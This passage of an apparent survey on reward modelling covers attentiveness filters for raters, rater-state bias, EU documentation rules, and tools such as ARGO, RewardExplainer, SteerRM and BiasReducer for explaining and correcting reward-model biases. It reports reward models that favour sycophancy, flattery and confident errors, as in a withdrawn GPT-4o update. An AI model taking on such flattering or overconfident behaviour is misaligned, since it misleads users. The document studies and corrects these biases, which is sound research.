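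P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 0.5 + η(μ − 0.5)

Here μ is how often fully attentive users would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone clicking at random to 1 for someone who always pays attention. If μ is 0.74, a user with η = 1 picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and one with η = 0.2 picks it 55%.

Suppose 80% of users have η = 0.98 and the rest have η = 0.2. A user who picks the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons is almost certainly attentive, while one who picks it in 30 of 50 has a 38% probability of being attentive. The platform then drops the users who seem least attentive and trains on everyone else's votes. The platform doesn't know the mix of users in advance, so Cai and Li estimate it with an algorithm that alternates between guessing each user's attentiveness from the current estimate of the mix and updating that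 estimate from the guesses.

The votes determine only the product of η and μ − 0.5. A fully attentive user (η = 1) with μ = 0.6 and a careless user (η = 0.2) with μ = 1 both pick the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li mostly assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons judged by engineers or language experts. The platform therefore still needs some known answers, though far fewer. With 30 expert judgements, an estimate of μ = 0.74 could easily be off by 0.08, which would make all users look more or less attentive than they are.

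They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using an existing reward model in place of an attentive person. In most of their tests, training on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive gave a better language model than training on everyone. With μ at 0.74, for example, this filter raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 60% to 64%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. The filter didn't help when both answers came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5, because it had no information to use.

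This overseer model assumes that users who don't favour the stronger model aren't paying attention. The assumption is simple enough to state in one sentence, so an auditor can easily see that a user who reads both answers carefully and prefers the weaker model's plainer style will look just like one who clicks at random. Cai and Li propose grouping users or taking their questions into account when their tastes differ, but the simulated users in the main tests all shared one taste. The filter would also keep an attentive user who likes flattery, as long as they usually chose the stronger model.

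### Changes in the rater's state

The same person may also judge differently after six hours of reading about abuse. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose adding the rater's state to the model, so that an answer's reward depends on the rater's strain as well as the text. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort.

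If a fraction f of the votes come from strained raters, who are δ more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's share of the votes rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a 50% share becomes 53%, and the reward model scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher. Reinforcement learning can magnify this small change. In the idealised case, the odds of producing the answer rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the factor is about 3.3.

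More votes won't remove the shift if they come from people working under the same conditions. Testing the reward model's agreement with held-out votes, as is usual, won't reveal the shift either, because strained raters produced those votes too. Shared conditions also make the votes less informative than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. By the same formula, a hundred calibration votes from a hundred people in one such group would provide about as much information as nine independent votes, which isn't enough to measure a length bias.

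Developers rarely record how raters feel, so the proposed audit relies on indirect signs. With timestamps and rater identities, an auditor can check whether votes drift during a session, whether the drift follows a run of distressing prompts, and whether many raters' votes change at once after a new company policy. If votes are stable after accounting for changes in topics, instructions and the models being compared, that would count against the hypothesis. An auditor who could add new comparisons might also show raters similar calibration pairs at the start and end of a shift, to distinguish changes in the rater from changes in the work.

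This is still a hypothesis. The numbers above are illustrations, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a pilot study, which they have not yet run, to check whether they can reliably measure the comforting style in AI answers. Even a positive result wouldn't show that strained raters caused that style. Showing that would require data that companies keep private, or an experiment on raters under stress, which would raise ethical problems.

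### Is it paternalistic to correct a vote?

All these corrections replace what somebody said with what a model implies they should have said. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but they say they reinterpret votes only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a language model that learned people's biases would pass them on to users who may accept its answers with little questioning.

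The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where a rater would probably accept the correction on seeing the reason for it. It is less convincing for some of the other biases in their data, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Someone who finishes a dull course because they paid for it may be making that mistake, or may care about finishing what they start. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that one can't tell which from behaviour alone, and the method has no step for asking the rater.

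Correction also assumes that the rater had a preference to recover, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine votes. If a rater had no opinion, correcting the vote attributes the developer's or the judge's view to the rater.

Whether a correction is legitimate also depends on what the developer wanted the votes for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. The last column below shows what each role implies for correcting votes.

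| Role of the votes | Coyne's example | When a developer may correct a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Whenever the designers disagree with it |
| Evidence about facts | Is this advice on a medicine's dose correct? | When there is better evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | When it misrepresents what the community thinks |
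| Authority | Should the AI say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Not merely because the designers think it wrong |

On this account, the Linda problem is a question of fact, so Horter and colleagues can justifiably discount the wrong answer, but the same formula would be inappropriate for votes on a political controversy. Similarly, Cai and Li's filter, which drops people who disagree with the majority, may be sensible when there is a right answer, but it defeats the purpose of votes that are meant to represent everyone.

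Whether a preference for long answers counts as an error depends on the rater's role. If a company wants concise answers and hires raters to apply that policy, their preference for long ones is an error of 0.8. If it wants to know what users enjoy, the same 0.8 may be part of what it set out to measure, in which case subtracting it would make the result less accurate. The same question arises with calibration pairs, because somebody has to judge that the two answers are equally good. Coyne treats checks against the designers' own answers as a sign of the extension role. A mathematical proof seems different, since its correctness doesn't depend on what the designers think.

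Raters often don't know which role they have. Coyne points to OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, which asked raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, their own views or community standards. Coyne also warns that a developer may claim to have deferred to experts or the public while keeping control, so that responsibility for harm seems to lie elsewhere. An explicit overseer model makes such a claim easier to check. If a company says that its system follows the public's values, an auditor can look for terms in the model that discount votes the company disagrees with.

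The distinction doesn't remove the disagreement about values, because somebody has to decide which role each question belongs to. The question in Coyne's election example has a factual answer, but Coyne treats the decision whether the AI should give that answer as a matter for public authority. A developer who saw the question as purely factual would feel free to correct the same votes. Coyne recommends separate training procedures for different qualities, and accepts that people could disagree in the same way about how to weigh those qualities against each other.

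### What the law requires developers to document

An outside auditor needs access to the assumptions to do any of this. The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation of them. For high-risk systems, such as certain AI used in regulated products, the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what must be documented. In the wording published before the law's amendment in July 2026, the list covers the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the system "is designed to optimise for". It also covers labelling procedures, where relevant, and the methods and data used for testing. The Act's list for general-purpose models, which include large language models, also includes assumptions and what the model is designed to optimise for.

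This wording is broad enough to cover an overseer model, but it doesn't mention one. The only assumptions about people that it specifically mentions concern those on whom the system will be used, not those who rated its answers. A provider could write that it trained a model to score highly on a reward learned from human comparisons, without disclosing that it treated all raters as equally reliable or rewarded longer answers as much as the raters did. It is unclear whether that would satisfy a regulator.

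The documentation also isn't public by default. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep it up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. Independent researchers would still depend on what a company chose to publish.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment postponed the high-risk duties and simplified documentation for smaller companies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as December 2027 for systems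 classed by their use and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By that month in 2026, only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had appeared, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

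## Inspecting and correcting a trained reward model

A trained reward model has billions of weights but contains no statements about people that an auditor could dispute. An auditor can still change an answer and see what happens to its score, study the network's internal activity, or look for patterns in the votes used to train the model. Researchers have built tools for all three, and some of the tools also correct the reward model.

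### Early tools for games and grid worlds

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the reward in small grid worlds and Atari games, then used saliency maps to find out what the networks relied on. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect the output. Researchers can make one by calculating how much the predicted reward changes when each pixel changes slightly, or when they blur one region at a time.

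In one grid world, an agent earns 1 point for moving onto a goal block. The reward network received images from before and after each move. It needed the earlier image to locate the goal, because an agent standing on the block hides it, but the saliency map showed that the network mostly ignored that image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output a reward whenever no goal block was visible, and they tested this with handmade images. When they removed the goal, the network output a reward of nearly 1. When they added a second goal, it output nearly 0 for an agent that had just reached the first.

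In the submarine game Seaquest, the network responded mostly to the score display. In Breakout, where the displayed score updates one step too late to help, it responded to the ball.

These maps didn't reveal how a system trained on the reward would behave. In a world with two goals, the network's outputs were badly wrong, yet an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The fault would have mattered if the world had contained an object that deleted goal blocks, because the agent would have earned a reward for touching it. A saliency map treats all changes in the output as equally important. But doubling every reward doesn't change behaviour, while swapping the best two outcomes may change it completely. Michaud and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security because they may miss a problem.

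Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, dealt with part of this by simplifying the reward before plotting it. They used potential shaping, a change to the reward that never alters which behaviour is best:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a leads from state s to state s′, γ is the discount rate, and Φ gives each state a number. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for reaching a goal, plus 1 for every step towards it and −1 for every step away. If we ignore discounting and set Φ to the distance from the goal, the step rewards cancel and only the 10 remains. The best route stays the same because the step rewards add up to the same total on every route from a given start to the goal.

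Jenner and Gleave had a program search for the potential function Φ that made the reward mostly zero or as smooth as possible. When they disguised a simple reward with potential shaping, the program recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from simulated demonstrations and comparisons remained noisy, and Jenner and Gleave concluded that much of the noise probably reflected real errors in what the networks had learned.

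### Turning a reward model's scores into a rubric

A reward for language can't be plotted on a grid, so the explanation has to be in words. OpenAI's ARGO, which Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe, takes in pairs of answers with the reward model's preferences and produces a rubric, a list of named criteria in ordinary language. It looks for a rubric that lets a separate language model, the judge, reproduce those preferences. In other words, it minimises

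average over the pairs of divergence(reward model's P(A over B), judge's P(A over B) using the rubric)

Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance of winning. The divergence is 0.002 if the judge gives A 70%, 0.11 if it gives 50%, and 0.46 if it gives 27%.

ARGO finds the rubric by reinforcement learning, in a loop with four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a training set, and its agreement with the reward model becomes the rubric's score.
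3. Training makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. ARGO rewrites the writer's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

The reward model and the judge stay fixed throughout. In one run, early rubrics contained elaborate rules, such as capping the overall score at 3 for any answer with an invented citation. The judge easily misapplied these rules, and agreement improved as the writer dropped most of them.

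Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on votes from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on votes from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

| | Ordinary users' reward model | Experts' reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Main criterion | Addresses the request directly | Gives exactly what was requested, with few extras |
| Accuracy | Matters less than concrete output, such as code or a list | Near the top of the list |
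| The user's premise | Accepting it confidently raises the score | Asking a specific question beats guessing |
| Caution | Refusing to guess can lower the score | Short refusals beat invented details |

The ordinary users' rubric favors concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" come with it. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on this reward could encourage confident errors and flattery like that of the withdrawn GPT-4o update. But the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the differences between their rubrics can't be attributed to the people alone.

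For the ordinary users, ARGO's rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs when fitted to the reward model's scores, and about 64% when fitted to the raw votes. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the votes, which makes the pattern easier to describe. Some of that noise may be real disagreement between users. In their main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model, and if it means the same here, the comparison favors the rubrics fitted to that model. Even at 76% accuracy, the rubric mispredicts about a quarter of pairs, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as a full description.

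ARGO makes the reward much easier to read, and a rubric is easy to edit, but an auditor still can't predict the effect of an edit. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how reliably it would work to delete a line, such as the one about inaccuracies, and train on what remains. They propose training a language model against an edited rubric and checking that the targeted behaviour changes without causing new problems.

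### Testing an explanation by rewriting the answer

A description can predict a reward model's preferences without identifying what causes them. If friendly answers also tend to be accurate, "it rewards friendliness" will predict many scores even if friendliness has no effect. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each explanation by editing the answers. Given two answers to a prompt and which one scored higher, the system proposes behaviours that might explain the difference. A language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. These edits should change as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour should raise the score and removing it should lower the score.

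He and colleagues also used the results to train the explainer. They first trained it to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then used direct preference optimization to favour explanations that had passed both tests over those that hadn't. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. The ranges below cover all three reward models and, for the trained explainer, three model sizes.

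| Explanations from | Passed both tests | Predicted which answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of attributes | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| The trained explainer | 38–48% | 82–92% |

Training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. About a quarter of useless explanations would pass both tests by chance if any change in the right direction counts as a pass and an irrelevant rewrite is equally likely to raise or lower the score. The best explainer for one reward model predicted that model's preference 92% of the time, but its explanations passed both tests only 48% of the time. An auditor who checked only the predictions would have trusted many explanations that failed at least one test.

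He and colleagues then looked for biases in one reward model, using explanations from 50 pairs. They identified six possible biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the topic, assertiveness, and precise statements of uncertainty. In their example of assertiveness, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy."

To correct these biases, they added the suspect behaviours to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. They also trained a comparison version on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, accuracy was:

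| Reward model | Original | More ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Much of the improvement came from extra training of any kind. The explanations themselves added about three points for two of the models and less than half a point for the third. General judging ability changed little.

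A language model also helped decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality, and that decision is open to dispute. For instance, a careful user may want an answer to state its uncertainty, although doing so can also be padding, as in the researchers' example, where the answer adds a confidence level that nothing in the question supports.

### What sparse autoencoders find in the votes

Inside a neural network, each layer represents a text as a list of perhaps thousands of numbers. Most of these numbers play a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one is not very informative. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts the list into a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then converts it back. Its training minimises

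(squared error in the recovered list) + λ × [sum of the sizes of the new entries]

The error term preserves the information, and the other term pushes as many entries as possible to zero. Each entry, called a feature, then tends to correspond to one recognisable thing, such as bold text. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* used this method to find the features that most raised or lowered the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

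Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, apply a sparse autoencoder to the votes instead, so their method, WIMHF, doesn't need a reward model. They represent each answer as a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, subtract one answer's list from the other's, and train the autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. They have a language model describe each feature in a phrase and keep only the descriptions that are also accurate on other pairs. They then use ordinary regression to estimate how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

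| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

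The features also show which preferences a dataset could reveal. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, more votes won't show whether people like formality. Combining datasets can cause a different problem, because jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred in Reddit and Chatbot Arena data but less likely in HH-RLHF.

On average, these few features captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The other third may include what an auditor most needs to know. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, since their representation of the text probably doesn't capture whether an answer is correct.

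An auditor can use a feature to find the votes responsible for a problem. On Chatbot Arena, the refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied, and users usually chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 clearest cases and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and the other scores didn't change significantly.

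### Switching off features in the reward model

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed *SteerRM* to stop reward models from favouring Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, without retraining them. They generated 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting and ran them through a reward model with a ready-made sparse autoencoder, which converts the model's internal activations into a list of features. They ranked the features by how much formatting activated them on average, divided by how much this varied between pairs. Whenever the reward model scores a new answer, SteerRM sets the top ten features to zero, converts the list back into activations, and passes them to the rest of the network.

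They tested this on six reward models with RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. Compared with the incorrect answer, the correct answer has better formatting in the Easy part, the same formatting in the Normal part, and worse formatting in the Hard part. The table shows the six models' average accuracy.

| Version of the reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
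| Original | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average formatting difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Setting the features to zero raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the Hard part and lowered it by 5.1 on the Easy part, where the models had relied on formatting to reach some correct verdicts. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to 30. A reward model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on all three parts, so most of the bias remained.

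The bottom row shows why the sparse autoencoder was useful. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers gave the best result on the Hard part but made the models much less accurate elsewhere, because that difference also contained information about quality. An auditor who tested only cases where formatting was misleading would have picked the worst version overall.

The method also worked on politeness. Adding polite phrases to the worse answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the edit restored it to 66.0%. But edits don't always transfer well. Sun and colleagues used features found in one reward model to edit another, called Tulu. Its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the Hard part but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the Easy part, probably because Tulu used the same features to score clarity or structure.

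Feature descriptions need checking too. One of the features responds to the asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown, but a language model had described it as responding to sections that highlight the key attributes of something. That sounds like a sensible thing to reward, and a reader can discover the error only by looking at the example texts.

### Biases that resist a simple edit

*One Bias After Another*, the source of the earlier test with short and wordy solutions, measured several biases in five public reward models. An older model favoured wordy solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, favoured short ones and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model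 could otherwise get right, the model favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

The researchers corrected some of these biases by removing a direction from the network's activations. They found the direction for uncertainty by taking the difference between the average activations for uncertain answers and for direct ones. Removing directions reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and the position bias in three of the models, with little loss of general accuracy. It didn't work for sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

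A small example shows why this happens. A reward model's last layer is a weighted sum, and removing a direction C from the internal list gives the same scores as changing the weights w to

new w = w − λ × [(w·C) / (C·C)] × C

where w·C is the sum of the products of matching entries, and λ is the strength of the edit, with 1 for complete removal. Suppose the list has only two entries, for accuracy and for length in hundreds of words, with weights of 1.0 and 0.4. If C is pure length, complete removal leaves weights of 1.0 and 0, as intended. But if longer answers in the auditor's examples also tended to be more accurate, C might be 0.6 accuracy and 0.8 length. Complete removal would then leave weights of 0.45 and −0.34, so accuracy would count for less than half as much and longer answers would lose points. A weaker edit, with λ at 0.25, would leave 0.86 and 0.22.

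#### A reusable set of edits

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepare a set of such edits in advance for attributes including length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and emoji use. They train an autoencoder with one feature assigned to each attribute, using both measurements such as word counts and rewrites that make an answer longer or shorter. For each attribute, they choose the λ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a set amount.

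Given a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how closely the scores follow them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the top few edits. This requires no data on which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Chatbot Arena votes where style conflicts with the preferred answer, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, a broader test of bias.

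Tests made up of misleading cases can't rule out overcorrection, as the SteerRM results showed. Liu and colleagues provided better evidence by training language models with the original and edited versions of one reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the models' answers.

| Language model | Trained with | Average words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
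| Qwen3-4B | Not yet trained | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | Original reward model | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | Edited reward model | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Not yet trained | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | Original reward model | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | Edited reward model | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

Here, changing the reward changed the trained systems as intended. ARGO's rubrics still lack this kind of evidence. However, the language models were small, and these measures don't show whether the edit also made the models agree less with users who were right.

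BiasReducer can correct only the attributes on its list. It also limits how much accuracy an edit can lose on held-out preferences, which assumes that those preferences are sound. If people overrated length in those too, an edit that correctly removed the bias would appear to reduce accuracy, and the limit would keep part of the bias in place.

### Did the raters want it?

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
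|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A reward network and an image | The parts of the image that affect the score |
| Reward simplification | A reward function | A simpler reward with the same best behaviour |
| ARGO | A reward model's preferences between answers | A rubric |
| RewardExplainer | Two answers and their scores | Behaviours that may explain the difference |
| WIMHF | Pairs of answers and people's votes | Named features and their effect on votes |
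| SteerRM | A reward model and pairs that differ in style | A reward model with some features switched off |
| BiasReducer | A reward model, a list of attributes and example answers | A reward model with new final weights |

The middle column does not record what raters would have wanted if they had noticed everything relevant. As in the earlier length example, raters who overrate length and raters who judge it correctly can cast the same votes. So even a perfect inspection tool could show only that longer answers score higher, not whether that is a mistake.

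A reward model's bias may not come from the raters' votes. In *One Bias After Another*, three reward models trained by the same procedure from different language models favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases, on the questions each could answer. The raters can't easily explain that spread. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also traces some biases to the language model that a reward model is built from. An auditor can check for this by training reward models on the same votes from several starting points. If a bias appears in only one of them, the votes alone didn't cause it.

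An auditor can use questions with known answers to show that a reward is wrong, but would have to show the raters the same pairs to find out whether they made the same mistake.

For open-ended answers, the auditor could tell raters what they missed and ask them to vote again. ARGO's rubric suggests that ordinary users accept small inaccuracies in return for usable code. Users who change their votes after learning of the inaccuracies probably overlooked them at first. If they still choose the code, they may have wanted something they could fix themselves. RewardExplainer's rewritten answers would suit this test because each differs from the original in roughly one respect. He et al. scored them with reward models, but people could judge them too.

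Movva and colleagues also compared their features with explanations that some raters had written. In 60.4% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This suggests that many of the features reflect things raters were aware of. But the choice-blindness experiment showed that people will give reasons for a choice they never made, so a written reason isn't conclusive evidence of why a rater preferred a response.

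Without this kind of evidence, a feature can be misleading, as the votes against sustainability show. Mentioning sustainability cut an answer's chances by 34 points, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, so the raters were probably objecting to the digression. A reward model might still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere. New votes on questions where sustainability matters would show whether that was a mistake.

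Sometimes raters answer a different question from the one the developer cares about. Sodhi and colleagues found that a reward model for web pages scored an attractive page with broken buttons above a plainer page. Its training data came from people comparing how pages looked. The raters may have judged appearance well, so the developer should check their instructions before trying to correct their votes.

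Evidence that raters meant their votes doesn't settle whether to train on those votes. People who asked Chatbot Arena for harmful content and voted against refusals probably wanted the content, so reversing their votes overrules them rather than correcting a mistake. Overruling raters is legitimate, on Coyne's account of what votes are for, if they are applying the developer's policy, but much harder to justify if their votes are supposed to carry authority. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which studies rewards designed to be readable from the start, concludes that an interpretable reward makes such choices visible but doesn't determine whose values should prevail.

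## Rewards built from named criteria with adjustable weights

Developers can build the reward from readable criteria, such as "overstates certainty", instead of explaining a finished reward model, and use feedback only to set each criterion's weight. The rubric is then the reward itself, whereas in ARGO, OpenAI's rubric approximates a reward model that stays in place. Developers usually still model the overseer with the plain Boltzmann choice rule.

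### Reward trees and ArmoRM

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) replaced the neural network with a decision tree for a simulated aircraft. The tree is a set of yes-or-no rules, such as "is the altitude below 50?", and each path through the rules ends in a leaf with one reward. The method uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a score for each flight from comparisons between flights. A leaf's reward is the average score per step of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time each flight spent there.

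The table shows how much performance a planner lost by using a learned reward instead of the true one. A loss of 100% would mean the planner did no better than flying at random, and a negative loss means it did better with the learned reward than with the true one.

| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0% | 12% |
| Chase a turning jet | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway | 1% | 5% |

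Each tree had only about 20 leaves, so a person could read a whole one, and could also trace a reward back to the votes. In one tree for the chase, flying below an altitude of 50 got a very low reward. Only four of the 200 flights had gone that low, for 30 steps in total, and they lost all 49 of their comparisons with flights that had passed through the neighbouring leaf. Reading the tree also showed a gap in what it had learned, because the ideal distance from the other jet was 20 but no rule used a distance below 43.3. A program with a known reward supplied all the votes, so the experiment doesn't show how well trees describe human preferences.

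Text has no measurements such as altitude for a tree to use, so ArmoRM uses a language model to predict an answer's ratings on 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*). A second, small network uses the prompt to set the objectives' weights, so safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a reward model with over 40 times as many parameters.

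Splitting the reward into named parts evidently didn't reduce accuracy on this test. However, an auditor can read the weights for a given prompt without being able to tell why the network produced them. Most of the 19 scores also rose with length, so Wang and colleagues subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. This assumes that length deserves no credit, and, like removing a length direction from a reward model, it can also remove some of the credit for accuracy.

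### From a constitution to a weighted sum

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a much longer list of criteria in *From Constitutions to Control*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which describes in ordinary prose how the models should behave, into 329 rubric items. The researchers then refined the items over several rounds of test grading. Each item has a definition, a scale, notes for the grader and the passage it came from. One item scores responses to users who argue cleverly for crossing an absolute limit, from 0 for holding firm to 2 for crossing the limit or coming close.

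Each item should measure one behaviour in one direction, because otherwise its weight has no clear meaning. For example, the researchers replaced an item on political balance with one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. The two items distinguish a balanced answer that develops both sides from one that develops neither.

They ran the experiments separately on three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored two to nine candidate answers per prompt on 89 of the items, which the researchers had chosen because scores on them varied enough or because they planned to adjust their weights. The same model then read the whole constitution and ranked the candidates by how well they followed it. A linear model connects the scores to the rankings:

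reward = [sum of weight × score over the 89 items]

P(answer is ranked next) = exp(reward) / [sum of exp(reward) over the answers not yet ranked]

The second line is the Boltzmann choice rule, applied once for each place in the ranking. It has no separate β, so a less consistent ranker ends up with smaller weights. Fitting the 89 weights took about 800 rankings per model, compared with the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. Much of this reduction is possible because the judges' own training already lets them recognize evasive or overconfident answers.

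Gaebler and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by adjusting a few weights, picking the highest-scoring candidate answer for each training prompt, and fine-tuning the model to imitate those picks. The item scores stay the same when the weights change, so an auditor can calculate which training answers a new weight would select before any training, though the effect on the trained model still has to be measured.

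In the tests, changing the weights mostly had the intended effect. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones made all three models' answers more conservative, even on subjects left out of the training, such as abortion and guns. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, because the test used requests where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. It also made some of the most conservative models more liberal, so the weights' effects weren't fully independent.

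### The weight on sycophancy

The text alone often doesn't show whether praise for a poem is flattery or an honest opinion, so the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer from the same model, and compares the two answers. If the original verdict is closer to what the user wanted to hear, the grader scores it for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 4. If it is further away, the grader counts it under a separate item called performative independence.

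The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's ranking prompt included the constitution, which discourages sycophancy, yet the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings would have encouraged it. An auditor could find this by reading that one weight, whereas Shapira and colleagues had to generate and score 128 replies to each question to detect the same tendency in black-box reward models.

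Changing the weights can correct a reward that favors flattery. Suppose a simplified reward has two criteria, specific feedback with a weight of 0.6 and sycophancy with a weight of 0.2. A flattering answer scores 2 and 3 on them, for a reward of 1.8, and an honest but vaguer answer scores 1 and 0, for a reward of 0.6. Setting the sycophancy weight to zero isn't enough, because the flattering answer still gets 1.2 and the honest one 0.6. The honest answer gets the higher reward only when the sycophancy weight is below −0.2.

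Gaebler and colleagues penalised both sycophancy and performative independence, so that a model wouldn't gain by contradicting the user for show. They asked the trained models to rate a text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for written arguments. With strong penalties, the gap was smaller than in the existing models they tested. Some gap remained, partly because a grading mistake can make the more sycophantic candidate look like the less sycophantic one.

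### Biased labels and missing features

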